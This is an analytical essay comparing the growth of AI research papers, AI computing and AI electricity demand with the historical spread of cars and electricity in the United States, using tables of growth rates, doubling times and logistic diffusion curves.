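Some of the evidence that easier writing has led to many more weak papers comes from editors and moderators. telescoper writes that superficially plausible but flawed articles make up much of the increase at the *Open Journal of Astrophysics*. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports more LLM writing in shorter papers, in crowded research areas and among authors who post often, as one would expect if people were using LLMs to produce papers in bulk. Kusumegi and colleagues found that among papers without LLM writing, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published, while among papers with LLM writing, they were less likely to be. Reviewers can no longer rely on polished writing as a rough sign of careful work.

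Avasthi argues the opposite. She says researchers with AI tools and automated laboratories can go from question to result in days instead of months, so an honest record of their work would contain more papers. She also defends small papers because a negative result or a single figure with its data can help another laboratory long before a full study would appear. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 health informatics articles, supports her view that LLM-assisted writing is not simply a marker of lower quality.

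A paper can also be correct and still add little. Torres (2026), in *No. 028*, describes a warning from the mathematician Eric Dolores-Cuenca that future paper mills will sell correct proofs written by AI. Checking for errors would not catch these proofs, and they would count as progress only if someone needed the theorems.

STOC, one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, has already changed its rules because of this problem. Its programme committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference now limits each author to five submissions, makes submissions public under their authors' names and requires a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The previous two conferences each drew about 800 submissions,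 but the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November 2026. The rules presumably discouraged some weak papers, so the number might otherwise have been higher.

Activity is easier to compare with finished products in software than in research. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (reported in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). If research followed the same pattern, 2.8 times as many papers would bring 1.3 times as many useful results. The increase in useful results could be larger or smaller than this, since a preprint is both a finished product and an intermediate step towards knowledge.

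For research, the most useful data would describe what papers contain. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) proposes looking at the number of results per paper, their originality and whether others can replicate them. The two explanations predict different changes in these and some related measures:

| Measure | If authors write more papers for the same research | If each author does more research |
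|---|---|---|
| New results per paper | Fall | Stay level or rise |
| Overlap between papers by the same author | Rises | Changes little |
| Share of papers that pass peer review at an unchanged standard | Falls | Stays level |
| Share of results that others replicate or build on | Falls | Stays level |

Peer review decisions would be the quickest way to tell whether the quality of papers has changed, but only if the standard for acceptance stayed the same. A conference that accepts a fixed number of papers will reject a larger share when submissions double, however good they are. It would be more reliable to give reviewers a random mixture of papers from 2024 and 2026 with the dates removed, and ask them to judge all the papers by the same criteria.

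## Records of how cars and electricity spread

Cars and kilowatt-hours are easier to count than AI papers, although the number of cars depends on whether vehicles such as minivans are included. The United States has long-running official records of both. Its car figures give the number of cars at a given time, while its electricity figures give the kilowatt-hours over a period. Neither shows how many households had a car or used electricity.

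### Motor vehicles in the United States

The Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997) lists registered cars, buses and trucks for every year from 1900, when there were 8,000, to 1995. A later official table, *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, 1990 to 2006, and Licensed Drivers*, gives the same totals for 1990 and 1995, so the two tables can be joined.

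| Period | Vehicles at end | Vehicles added | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1910 | 0.47 million | 0.46 million | 50.2% | 1.7 years |
| 1910–1920 | 9.2 million | 8.8 million | 34.7% | 2.3 years |
| 1920–1930 | 26.7 million | 17.5 million | 11.2% | 6.5 years |
| 1930–1940 | 32.5 million | 5.7 million | 2.0% | 36 years |
| 1940–1950 | 49.2 million | 16.7 million | 4.2% | 17 years |
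| 1950–1960 | 73.9 million | 24.7 million | 4.2% | 17 years |
| 1960–1970 | 108.4 million | 34.6 million | 3.9% | 18 years |
| 1970–1980 | 155.8 million | 47.4 million | 3.7% | 19 years |
| 1980–1990 | 188.8 million | 33.0 million | 1.9% | 36 years |
| 1990–2000 | 221.5 million | 32.7 million | 1.6% | 43 years |
| 2000–2006 | 244.2 million | 22.7 million | 1.6% | 43 years |

Growth was closest to exponential between 1905 and 1917. The number of vehicles rose from 78,800 to 5.1 million, almost six doublings in 12 years, and annual growth stayed between 32% and 57%. It fell to 20% in 1918 and never again reached 25%. On a graph with a linear scale, the steepest decade is the 1970s, when Americans added 47 million vehicles, although growth averaged 3.7% a year.

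Most of the slowdown came before the Depression. Registrations grew by 23% in 1923 but only 5% in 1927, when the economy was still booming. They then fell by 9.7% between 1930 and 1933 and did not pass their 1930 level until 1936. They fell again during the Second World War, by 12.7% between 1941 and 1944, when car factories had switched to military production. From 1945 to 1950 they grew by 9.6% a year as people made purchases the war had delayed. The table therefore shows the same average growth rate for the 1940s and 1950s, although growth was steady only in the 1950s.

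The oil shock of the 1970s had a smaller effect. Growth in the number of vehicles dropped from 5.8% in 1973 to 2.3% in 1975, then recovered to 4.2% the next year. The number kept rising throughout, since expensive petrol gives people a reason to drive less but not necessarily to scrap their cars.

Registrations give only an upper limit on the share of households with a car. Brower, Ruggles and Sutch, in *Households, by farm-nonfarm residence*, put the number of American households at 16.0 million in 1900 and 20.2 million in 1910. That works out to one vehicle for every 2,000 households in 1900 and one for every 43 in 1910, so at most 2.3% of households owned a car in 1910. The true share was lower, because firms owned some cars and some rich families had several. By 1950 there were 40.2 million cars in private or commercial ownership and, according to the U.S. Census Bureau, 46.0 million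 homes. That is 87 cars for every 100 homes, but many homes still had none.

The number of vehicles per person shows how close the country later came to saturation. Dividing vehicle counts by the census populations in the Iowa Data Center's *Urban and Rural Population for the U.S. and all States* gives 0.69 vehicles per person in 1980, 0.76 in 1990 and 0.79 in 2000. The ratio grew 1.0% a year in the 1980s and 0.4% a year in the 1990s. Population growth accounted for about three quarters of the increase in vehicles in the 1990s. In 2006 there were 244 million vehicles and 203 million licensed drivers, or 1.2 vehicles per licensed driver.

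### Electricity use in the United States

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy* covers 1902 to 1970 and gives household use separately from 1912.

| Period | Total use at end (billion kWh) | Annual growth | Doubling time | Household use at end (billion kWh) | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1902–1912 | 25.0 | 15.3% | 4.9 years | 0.9 | – | – |
| 1912–1920 | 57.1 | 10.9% | 6.7 years | 3.2 | 17.0% | 4.4 years |
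| 1920–1930 | 115.8 | 7.3% | 9.8 years | 11.0 | 13.2% | 5.6 years |
| 1930–1940 | 181.7 | 4.6% | 15.4 years | 24.1 | 8.1% | 8.9 years |
| 1940–1950 | 396.3 | 8.1% | 8.9 years | 72.2 | 11.6% | 6.3 years |
| 1950–1960 | 848.7 | 7.9% | 9.1 years | 196.3 | 10.5% | 6.9 years |
| 1960–1970 | 1,641.7 | 6.8% | 10.5 years | 453.0 | 8.7% | 8.3 years |

Electricity never grew as fast in this record as cars did before 1920, partly because the record starts in 1902. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station in New York, the country's first commercial central power station, opened in 1882 with 59 customers, and the industry's fastest percentage growth was probably over by 1902.

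Electricity use grew near-exponentially for much longer. From 1920 to 1970 total use rose 29-fold, or 6.9% a year, doubling about every ten years. The main interruption was the Depression. Between 1929 and 1932 total use fell by 15% and industrial use by 23%, but household use rose by 22%. Between 1941 and 1944 the number of vehicles fell by 13%, while total electricity use rose by 35%, partly because of wartime factories making weapons and materials.

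Some of the growth in electricity use came from the nuclear energy industry rather than from more people taking up electricity. The Census Bureau lists this industry separately. Its use rose from 3.8 billion kWh in 1950 to 60.7 billion in 1956, which accounted for almost a fifth of the increase in the country's total use.

Growth slowed sharply after 1970. EPRINC, an energy policy research foundation, calculates that American electricity production grew by 2.4% a year from 1981 to 2002, a rate that doubles production in 29 years, and by 0.5% a year from 2003 to 2023, a rate that doubles it in 139 years. The slowdown was gradual at first. Demand grew more slowly in each decade from the 1950s to the 2000s than in the one before, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Outlook 2012*.

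Growth in electricity consumption has since picked up to an average of 2.1% a year over the latest five years, after 15 nearly flat years, according to official figures reported by the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities. Production rose by 2.8% in 2025 to a record 4,430 billion kWh, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again* (2026). Data centres, including those that run AI, are one cause of the growth.

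Recent growth in US power demand is smaller than in the 1950s in percentage terms but larger in kilowatt-hours. Ritchie, in *How unprecedented is power demand growth in the United States?*, writes that growth of 8% to 10% a year in the 1950s and 1960s added only about 40 billion kWh a year. The Census Bureau's series shows average increases of 45 billion kWh a year in the 1950s and 79 billion in the 1960s. The 2.8% increase in 2025 added about 120 billion kWh.

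*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* gives a continuous growth rate of 0.0214 a year for total world energy use between 1964 and 2024, and 0.0289 a year for world electricity use more recently. At these rates, energy use doubles in 32 years and electricity use in 24. World electricity use is still growing faster than American use did in the two decades to 2023, as one would expect if many countries are at an earlier stage.

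### Why electricity use grew and then slowed

Falling prices helped electricity to spread. *Power Magazine*, citing *The Economist*, reports that American electricity prices fell by an average of 6% a year between 1890 and 1920, after adjusting for inflation. At that rate, a kilowatt-hour in 1920 would have cost about a sixth of its 1890 price. Bigger and more efficient steam turbines made much of this possible. Power stations in the early 1930s needed less than a quarter of the fuel per kilowatt-hour that those in 1902 had needed.

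In the 1970s the price trend reversed. Oil, gas and coal became much more expensive, and electricity prices rose by an average of 11% a year before adjusting for inflation. Growth in demand fell to just over 4% a year.

Demand was still flat decades later for reasons other than expensive fuel. The U.S. Energy Information Administration points to slower population growth, a shift towards industries that use less energy, efficiency standards, and the fact that most homes already had major appliances. A family that already has a refrigerator usually replaces it instead of buying a second, and a new one uses less than a third as much electricity as one from the late 1970s. Replacing old appliances can therefore reduce electricity consumption even while people buy more of other devices.

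### Homes with electricity

The share of homes with electricity over time is a true diffusion curve. About 8% of American homes had it in 1907. Gizmodo, a technology website, gives 35% for 1920 and nearly 68% for 1929. The U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census* gives 78.7% for 1940, the first year the census asked about lighting, and describes access today as nearly universal.

Up to 1929, the share of homes with electricity fits a logistic curve well. On such a curve, the logarithm of the ratio of homes with electricity to homes without it rises in a straight line with slope r. Here r was 0.14 between 1907 and 1920 and 0.15 between 1920 and 1929. If r had stayed at about that level, about 91% of homes would have had electricity by 1940, but the actual share was 78.7%.

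One reason for the shortfall is the Depression. Another is that most homes still without electricity were on farms, which were much harder to connect. About 85% of nonfarm American homes already had electricity at the end of the 1920s. Only 10.9% of farms had it in 1935, according to *Rural Lines—USA*, an official history of the Rural Electrification Administration, the federal agency that financed rural power lines.

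Cost held back rural electrification more than engineering did. By 1915 engineers could transmit power as far as 100 miles, and most farmers lived within that distance of a generating station. Power companies usually charged farmers $2,000 to $3,000 per mile of line, plus a higher rate per kilowatt-hour than city customers paid. At three farms per mile, the density that later made a federal loan likely, the line alone would have cost each farm about $670 to $1,000. Companies doubted that rural lines would be profitable and argued that farmers could not afford to wire their houses and buy appliances.

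Morris Cooke, an electrical engineer who became the agency's first head in 1935, disagreed. He and a small staff had added up labour and material costs and found that rural lines could be built for $300 to $1,500 a mile less than the companies claimed. The agency lent mainly to cooperatives that farmers set up, and it had approved $227 million in loans by the end of 1939. The farm census published by USDA, the federal agriculture department, counted about 450,000 farms with electricity in 1920, 2.0 million in 1940 and 2.8 million in 1945, or 47.6% of all farms. The share eventually passed 98%.

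Farmers took to cars much sooner than to electricity. Cooke cited a survey of the Mississippi Valley in which seven farms had a car for each one that had electricity. If the same ratio had held across the country in 1935, about three quarters of farms would have had a car. Cooke used the survey to argue that farmers could afford electricity, and the valley may not have been typical. But the difference makes sense, because a farmer could buy a car alone, whereas a power line was affordable only if enough neighbours signed up.

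### More users and more use per user

For electricity in homes, three factors multiply to give total consumption:

household electricity use = homes × share connected × use per connected home

U.S. households used 72.2 billion kWh of electricity in 1950. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Electric Power Monthly* (2026) reports 1,450 billion kWh for 2023, 20 times as much. The number of homes rose 2.9-fold, from 46.0 million in 1950 to 132.7 million in 2024. The share of homes with electricity was already 78.7% in 1940, so its later rise can have contributed very little. Average use per home rose about sevenfold, from 1,570 kWh a year to about 10,900, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

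The share of homes with electricity levelled off around the middle of the 20th century, while household consumption doubled every seven or eight years until 1970. Household consumption tripled in the 1940s, although connecting every remaining home would have raised the share connected by only 27%.

Use per home later levelled off as well. *Annual residential electricity consumption 1948–2013*, a chart in Carolina Country, a magazine for members of electric cooperatives, shows average growth of over 7% a year from 1948 to 1978, as people bought appliances and air conditioning, and less than 1% a year afterwards. So most of the sevenfold increase since 1950 must have happened before 1978. The two slowdowns came decades apart, and both affected the growth rate of total consumption.

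The same separation is harder for cars. Registrations show how many vehicles there were but not who owned them or how far they travelled.

### How long technologies take to reach other countries

American records cover a country that adopted both technologies early. *The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) covers 104 technologies in 161 countries over about 200 years, ending in 2003. The technologies in CHAT (Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology) range from steamships and looms to mobile phones and kidney dialysis. The dataset measures electricity by gross output in kilowatt-hours.

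Comin and Hobijn distinguish between extensive and intensive measures of how technologies spread. Extensive measures give the share of potential adopters who have adopted a technology, such as the share of homes with electricity. Intensive measures, such as kilowatt-hours and vehicles per person, also capture how much of it each adopter uses. Most historical data are intensive, because extensive measures require surveys of individual households or firms. They also require deciding who counts as a potential adopter, which can change as a technology improves. For example, a remote farm was hardly a potential customer of a power station before long-distance transmission.

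Comin and Hobijn put different technologies on one scale by converting intensive measures into years behind the United States. A country's "usage lag" in a given year is the time since the United States last used the technology as intensively as that country did that year. If the United States was at the same level twice, the lag starts from the later date. It had 31.0 million vehicles in both 1939 and 1945, so a lag measured from that level would start in 1945.

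The same idea works within a country. In 1935, 10.9% of American farms had electricity, a level that American homes as a whole had reached in about 1909 on the logistic curve above, so farms were about 26 years behind. Farms reached 47.6% in 1945, about 22 years after homes as a whole. They lagged further behind cities, because the national figures include farms. This is consistent with *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), which says that electricity took over 30 years to reach farm households after urban electrification.

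In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) found that over the last two centuries, the delay between rich and poor countries' adoption of new technologies shrank, but the gap in how intensively they used them widened. They estimate that differences in adoption dates explain a significant part of the growing income gap between countries in the 19th century, while differences in intensity of use explain its growth in the 20th.

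A country with one power station may use very little electricity for decades, so the date of first adoption is a poor measure of use. The same is true of AI in research fields.

CHAT's series also continue after a newer technology has started to replace an old one, so a fall in the number of sailing ships can reflect the spread of steamships. One of several remedies Comin and Hobijn suggest is to end each country's series in the year when use peaked. This works for sailing ships but could mislead for American vehicles, whose number peaked temporarily in 1930 and 1941 before rising much further.

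### How reliable the early figures are

The earliest car figures are the least reliable. The Federal Highway Administration took most of its data from the states but notes that it also had to use other sources and "make numerous estimates". The round figure of 8,000 for 1900 looks like one of these estimates. If the true number was 4,000, growth in the 1900s averaged 61% a year instead of 50%, and if it was 16,000, growth averaged 40%. The rate of 34.7% for the 1910s does not depend on the 1900 figure and is measured from a much larger number of vehicles.

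Changes in definition can matter more than counting errors. In 1985 the agency moved minivans and similar vehicles from the car category to the truck category. The number of trucks rose by 15% that year, and the number of cars fell slightly. The number of cars peaked in 1989, but the total number of vehicles kept growing in most years after that, so the peak doesn't necessarily mean that Americans had begun to give up driving. The total is safer for long comparisons because moving vehicles between categories doesn't change it.

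Electricity use before 1920 is known only for 1902, 1907, 1912 and 1917, so the record can't show booms and slumps between those years. Later figures depend on what counts as demand. *Annual Energy Outlook 2012* gives growth of 9.8% a year from 1949 to 1959, while the Census Bureau's total, which includes transmission losses and electricity that factories generated for themselves, implies 8.5%. The bureau also changed its classification in 1955, which may explain part of the apparent 14% jump in total use that year.

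Estimates of who had electricity disagree most. NRECA, the association of rural electric cooperatives, says that 57.3% of people had it in the early 1920s, far above the 35% of homes in 1920. NRECA's figure for farms in 1940 is 25%, but USDA's count of 2.0 million implies about a third. Some of the confusion comes from farms with their own generators, which a survey of electric lighting would include but a count of power-station customers would not. An error of eight percentage points in 1940 would shift the date at which farms reached a given level by only a few years, but it would greatly change their estimated growth rate. From 1940 to 1945, the share of farms with electricity grew by about 7% a year if it started at a third, and by almost 14% a year if it started at 25%.

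## AI papers, cars and electricity on one scale

Growth rates can be compared even when the things counted differ, so one table can cover AI papers, American vehicles and American electricity. No published study appears to compare counts of AI papers with either historical record, so the comparison below is a new calculation from the original counts. Most periods last ten or eleven years, to roughly match the eleven that Stanford HAI covers.

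The vehicle figures come from the Federal Highway Administration. The electricity figures for 1902 to 1912 come from the Census Bureau, and those from 1949 onwards, which measure net generation, come from the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Overview, Selected Years, 1949-2011*. The latest arXiv figures come from MoClaw, a company that counted submissions in three arXiv categories covering artificial intelligence, machine learning and language.

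| Series | Period | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicles | 1900–1910 | 50.2% | 1.7 years |
| **AI preprints, four arXiv categories** (Krenn and colleagues) | Record to 2020 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| US vehicles | 1910–1920 | 34.7% | 2.3 years |
| **AI preprints, three arXiv categories** (MoClaw) | 2018–2025 | 30.7% | 2.6 years |
| US electricity | 1902–1912 | 15.3% | 4.9 years |
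| US vehicles | 1920–1930 | 11.2% | 6.5 years |
| US electricity | 1949–1960 | 8.9% | 8.1 years |
| **AI papers in computer science** (Stanford HAI) | 2013–2024 | 8.8% | 8.2 years |
| US electricity | 1950–1970 | 7.9% | 9.1 years |
| US vehicles | 1950–1970 | 4.0% | 17.5 years |
| US electricity | 2000–2010 | 0.8% | 85 years |

Stanford HAI's count of AI papers rose 2.53-fold in the 11 years to 2024, almost exactly as fast as American electricity generation, which rose 2.56-fold in the 11 years to 1960. The arXiv count of Krenn and colleagues doubled every 23 months, which is faster than the number of vehicles grew in the 1910s. The closest match is vehicle growth over the whole period from 1900 to 1920, when the number doubled every 23.6 months.

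AI research therefore grew like the early car by arXiv's count and like post-war electricity by Stanford HAI's. Both counts are correct, but electricity is the better comparison for AI research as a whole, because much of arXiv's growth came from researchers starting to post their papers there.

MoClaw's count rose from 17,635 papers to 114,888 in seven years, which is a doubling time of 2.6 years. The 2.3 years MoClaw gives is too short because it comes from dividing 70 by the annual growth rate of 30.7%, a rule of thumb that works only for low rates. If the totals are the sum of the three categories, they also double-count papers listed in two of them.

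### Annual output and running totals

Papers and kilowatt-hours are counted per year, while registered vehicles are counted as a total at a given time. A like-for-like comparison of papers with vehicles requires either the number of new vehicles each year or the cumulative number of papers.

The yearly increase in registrations, which is a flow, rose from 156,500 vehicles in 1910 to 1.66 million in 1920, or 26.7% a year, and then only to 2.02 million in 1929, or 2.2% a year. AI papers have grown about four times as fast as this increase did in the 1920s, although the table above shows vehicles ahead in that decade. The increase leaves out new cars that replaced scrapped ones, so sales probably grew faster.

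Calculating the cumulative total of AI papers requires the number published before 2013, but Stanford HAI's count does not go back that far. The next table therefore assumes that annual output grew at a constant rate before 2013 and by 8.8% a year afterwards.

| Assumed growth before 2013 | Running total in 2013 | Running total in 2024 | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier papers ignored | 0.10 million | 2.03 million | 31% | 2.5 years |
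| 15% a year | 0.78 million | 2.71 million | 12% | 6.1 years |
| 8.8% a year | 1.26 million | 3.19 million | 8.8% | 8.2 years |
| 5% a year | 2.14 million | 4.07 million | 6.0% | 12 years |

Every row adds the same 1.93 million papers after 2013. AI research looks like the car in the 1910s if we ignore the earlier papers, and like the car in the 1920s if we assume 15% growth before 2013.

Ahmad and colleagues published a series that shows the same effect, with annual and cumulative totals for papers containing the phrase "artificial intelligence". The annual total grew by 16.5% a year from 2008 to 2017, close to the rate for American electricity between 1902 and 1912. The cumulative total grew by 38% a year, faster than vehicles in the 1910s, but only because the running count starts in 2008.

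Converting annual counts to a running total matters much less for arXiv, because the record starts when there were hardly any AI preprints. Tang and colleagues counted 117,509 up to the end of 2019, including 33,396 from that year, which increased the total by 40%. Vehicle registrations grew by between 41% and 45% in each year from 1915 to 1917. The growth of AI on arXiv therefore still resembles that of the early car when the total number of preprints is compared with the number of registered vehicles.

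### The year chosen as the start

Keeping the length of the period at 11 years and moving only its start produces very different cars:

| Period | Annual growth in US vehicles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1905–1916 | 41.6% | 2.0 years |
| 1910–1921 | 32.7% | 2.5 years |
| 1915–1926 | 22.0% | 3.5 years |
| 1920–1931 | 9.9% | 7.3 years |
| 1925–1936 | 3.2% | 22 years |

Almost any growth rate for AI papers matches some period in this record. Electricity's growth rates span a narrower range, but its 11-year averages still fall from 8.9% for 1949–1960 to 6.2% for 1965–1976 and 2.4% for 1975–1986.

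Two periods with similar average growth can also differ greatly from year to year. AI papers grew by an average of 8.8% a year, which is between the rates for vehicles of 9.9% in 1920–1931 and 8.0% in 1921–1932. The number of vehicles nearly tripled from 1920 to 1929, then fell by 2% over the next two years as the Depression began. AI papers had no such reversal, and ending their record in 2023 instead of 2024 would only raise the average from 8.8% to 9.1%.

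### Growth from a small base

Vehicle registrations rose by 85% in 1901, when Americans added 6,800 vehicles, and by 8.2% in 1929, when they added two million. The earliest years therefore have a large effect on the average growth rate. Registrations grew by 42.3% a year from 1900 to 1920, but by 37.4% a year from 1905 to 1920.

arXiv's AI categories began on a similarly small scale. According to Open Data Pages' *Number of AI-related research papers published, from 2000-2024*, there were only 154 AI papers on arXiv in 2000. Another 100 papers would have raised that year's total by 65%, while the same 100 would have raised Stanford HAI's total for 2024 by 0.04%. A small base does not always mean fast growth, however. The arXiv count grew only modestly until 2011 and then almost doubled in 2012, so an average that starts in 2000 would be lower than one that starts in 2011.

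The United States had 108,100 vehicles in 1906, close to the 102,000 AI papers published in 2013. In the 11 years after each date, the number of vehicles rose 47-fold and the number of papers 2.5-fold. Vehicles had more room to grow because there was fewer than one for every hundred households in 1906, while AI papers already made up more than a fifth of computer science papers in 2013.

### Distance from the ceiling

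Post-war electricity use and the number of AI papers grew at the same rate, but they may have been at very different stages. By 1949 most American homes had electricity, and household consumption was growing mainly because each home used more. The number of AI papers has no known upper limit, so it's unclear whether it is at a comparable stage.

AI's share of computer science papers has a maximum, so one can calculate its logistic growth rate r, as one can for the share of homes with electricity. On a logistic curve, r is the same at every stage, so comparing values of r does not favor the one at an earlier stage.

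AI's share of computer science papers rose from 21.6% in 2013 to 40.9% in 2024, which gives r = 0.084. For American homes with electricity, r was between 0.14 and 0.15 before the Depression. Electricity therefore spread nearly twice as fast, making the same rise in six or seven years instead of 11.

This result assumes that AI's share of computer science papers could eventually reach 100%. If the share levels off at 60% instead, r is 0.12, and if it levels off at 50%, r is 0.16, slightly faster than electricity. The ranking of AI and electricity therefore depends on the assumed ceiling, so the comparison is not very reliable until it is clear where AI's share is levelling off.

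### Whether the unit stays the same

A kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy every year, but statisticians can change which ones they count. U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) figures before 1989 leave out most of the electricity that factories generated for themselves. They show growth of 7.9% a year from 1950 to 1970, while the Census Bureau's broader series shows 7.4%. Factories were presumably buying a growing share of their power from utilities, which would raise the narrower count, just as the move to preprints raised arXiv's. In 1989 the EIA began to include independent producers and more industrial plants, and recorded generation rose 9.6%, although retail sales of electricity rose only 2.7%.

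The car is a less stable unit. About 128 million cars were registered in both 1984 and 1995, while the total number of vehicles rose by 21%, partly because minivans were reclassified in 1985. Even a count of all vehicles gives a 1910 car the same weight as a 1990 car.

The AI paper is the least stable of the three units, because its content changed considerably between 1994 and 2020. Krenn and colleagues connected concepts that appear together in the titles or abstracts of AI papers. The concept with the most connections was "decision tree" in 1994, "logic program" in 2000 and "neural network" from 2015. They also found that, over time, a smaller share of concepts accounted for a larger share of the connections. They suggest that either a few methods, such as deep learning, have come to dominate the field, or authors now use more consistent terms.

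If the average AI paper of 2024 contained 20% less research than that of 2013, a hypothetical figure, the amount of research would have grown by 6.6% a year instead of 8.8%. That would be slower than American electricity in the 1960s, which grew by 7.3% a year.

Sometimes only the description of the growth changes. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025) says that AI publications "nearly tripled" between 2013 and 2023, while the following year's edition says that they "more than doubled" between 2013 and 2024. The later edition's figures imply a 2.4-fold rise by 2023, or 9.1% a year. Tripling in ten years would have required 11.6% a year, about the rate for vehicles in the 1920s.

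### AI's electricity demand extended to 2050

Some published work compares AI with earlier growth using measures other than papers. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* extrapolates AI's electricity demand and finds it will equal all other electricity use by about 2050. It puts AI's share of world electricity use at 1.5% in 2024 and the continuous growth rate of AI's demand at 0.15 a year over the latest five years, compared with an average of 0.127 since 2015.

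If AI's share is s, its demand grows at rate a and all other demand grows at rate b, the two are equal after t years, where

t = ln((1 − s)/s)/(a − b)

The date is sensitive to all three inputs:

| AI's share in 2024 | AI growth rate | Growth rate of other demand | Year of parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.15 | 0 | 2052 |
| 1.5% | 0.15 | 0.02 | 2056 |
| 1.5% | 0.15 | 0.0289 | 2059 |
| 1.5% | 0.127 | 0.0289 | 2067 |
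| 0.3% | 0.15 | 0.0289 | 2072 |

A date near 2050 requires non-AI energy demand to stop growing, but in the paper's own simulation it grows at 0.02 a year. The paper gives 0.0289 as the recent growth rate of world electricity use.

The starting share of 1.5% is also doubtful, because it probably covers everything data centres do, including running websites, storing files and processing payments. The paper's growth rates also come from a series for the capacity of all data centres. Stanford HAI reports an estimated power demand of about 9,400 megawatts for AI systems in 2024 and 47,000 for all data centres except those for cryptocurrency. At that ratio, AI would account for a fifth of the 1.5%, or 0.3%, as in the last row.

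But AI's part is growing much faster than the rest. Stanford HAI estimates that AI data centres had a power capacity of 13.5 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 29.6 gigawatts a year later. If a share of 0.3% doubled every year, it would reach parity in about 2033. The extrapolated date can therefore fall anywhere from 2033 to 2072, depending mainly on whether the growth rate used is that of AI or of data centres.

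American electricity use gives some idea of how long such growth can last. It grew 15.3% a year from 1902 to 1912, slightly less than the 16.2% a year that a continuous rate of 0.15 produces. Over the next 28 years, which included the Depression, it rose about sevenfold, compared with 67-fold at a continuous rate of 0.15. If AI's demand started at 1.5% in 2024 and also rose about sevenfold over 28 years, while other demand grew at a continuous rate of 0.0289, AI's demand would be only about 5% of other demand in 2052.

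The paper lists several forces that could slow AI's growth: expensive electricity, more efficient hardware, a shift from training models to running them, and a shortage of human-written text to train on. Its simulation leaves these out and holds the growth rates constant. In its most extreme calculation, all the world's energy use, 633 exajoules a year, grows at a rate of 0.15 per year, and waste heat brings the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. The calculation shows that growth at that rate has to stop, but it doesn't help estimate when.

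### AI doubling times and Moore's law

O'Neill and colleagues compare 12 measures of AI with Moore's law, which has a doubling time of about 24 months. Nine of the 12 grow faster than that.

| Measure | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|
| Smallest model to pass 60% on a general-knowledge test (halving time) | 3.3 |
| Computing used to train leading models | 5.3 |
| Difficulty of tasks AI completes | 6.8 |
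| Size of leading models | 8.9 |
| Private investment in AI robotics | 9.5 |
| Installed Nvidia computing power | 9.8 |
| Private investment in generative AI | 11.3 |
| New generative AI companies | 22.0 |
| Energy efficiency of leading AI hardware | 22.7 |
| Private investment in AI | 27.1 |
| AI patents granted | 30.4 |
| New industrial robots in China | 37.0 |

The table's 12 measures do not include publications. Stanford HAI's count, with a doubling time of 8.2 years (98 months), would be the slowest by a wide margin, while the arXiv count, at 23 months, would be slightly faster than Moore's law. Even patents, the measure in the table most similar to papers, grew by 31.5% a year, over three times as fast as Stanford HAI's count.

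O'Neill and colleagues selected measures in a way that favours fast and steady growth. They fitted exponential curves to 298 series and kept those with a positive doubling time, a reasonably close fit and a fairly narrow margin of error. This left 158, from which they chose 12 they considered representative. Because these criteria excluded flat, falling or erratic series, the table shows how fast AI's growing measures grow but not how common such growth is. Some estimates also rest on little data. The shortest doubling time comes from five observations, and the one for investment in robotics could be anything from 6 to 22 months.

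The measures also mix stocks, such as installed computing power, with flows, such as investment. Stanford HAI reports that total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Part of the difference comes from an exceptional surge in 2023. The total also starts from almost nothing in 2022, which raises its growth rate, just as starting a running total of papers in 2013 does.

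O'Neill and colleagues claim that AI far outpaces earlier technologies. This is true of their fastest measures, such as training compute, which grew faster than anything in the records of cars or electricity. Those measures track computing power and performance, though, so a fair historical comparison would be with the power of engines or the output of generators, not the number of cars on the road. Moore's law is also only one possible standard. The number of American vehicles doubled every 20 months between 1900 and 1910, faster than Moore's law and five of the 12 measures of AI.

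### A chart of four technology waves

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) charts the spread of personal computers, the internet, smartphones and AI, and calls AI the fastest-spreading technology in history. It reports the first three as shares of the world's population: about 10% for computers by the mid-1990s, about 50% for the internet by 2018, and over 60% for smartphones by 2020. It reports AI as a number of users instead, with "hundreds of millions" within one or two years and billions more using it indirectly through search engines and other software.

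As a share of the world's eight billion people, 200 million users is 2.5% and 900 million is 11%. AI was therefore at or below the level computers had reached by the mid-1990s, and far below the other two. It may still have reached that level much faster, since computers needed nearly two decades, but the claim in the chart that AI has the "broadest diffusion curve in history" does not follow from these figures.

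Including indirect users would raise AI's share, but it would also change what counts as adoption. Someone whose search engine adds an AI summary has not chosen to use AI the way a computer buyer has chosen to use a computer. Makrehchi also starts measuring the two technologies at different stages. The internet's adoption time starts in the late 1980s or early 1990s, well before most people could get a connection, while AI's starts with the release of products that anyone already online could try. AI also needed no new equipment in the home, which would help it spread faster than computers, cars or electricity and makes a short adoption time weaker evidence that people value it more.

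### How long fast growth lasts

The best reason to compare AI papers with cars and electricity is that the older records are complete enough to show how periods of rapid growth end. Anyone who extrapolates a growth rate needs to know roughly how long such rates usually last, and we can't learn that from AI's recent history.

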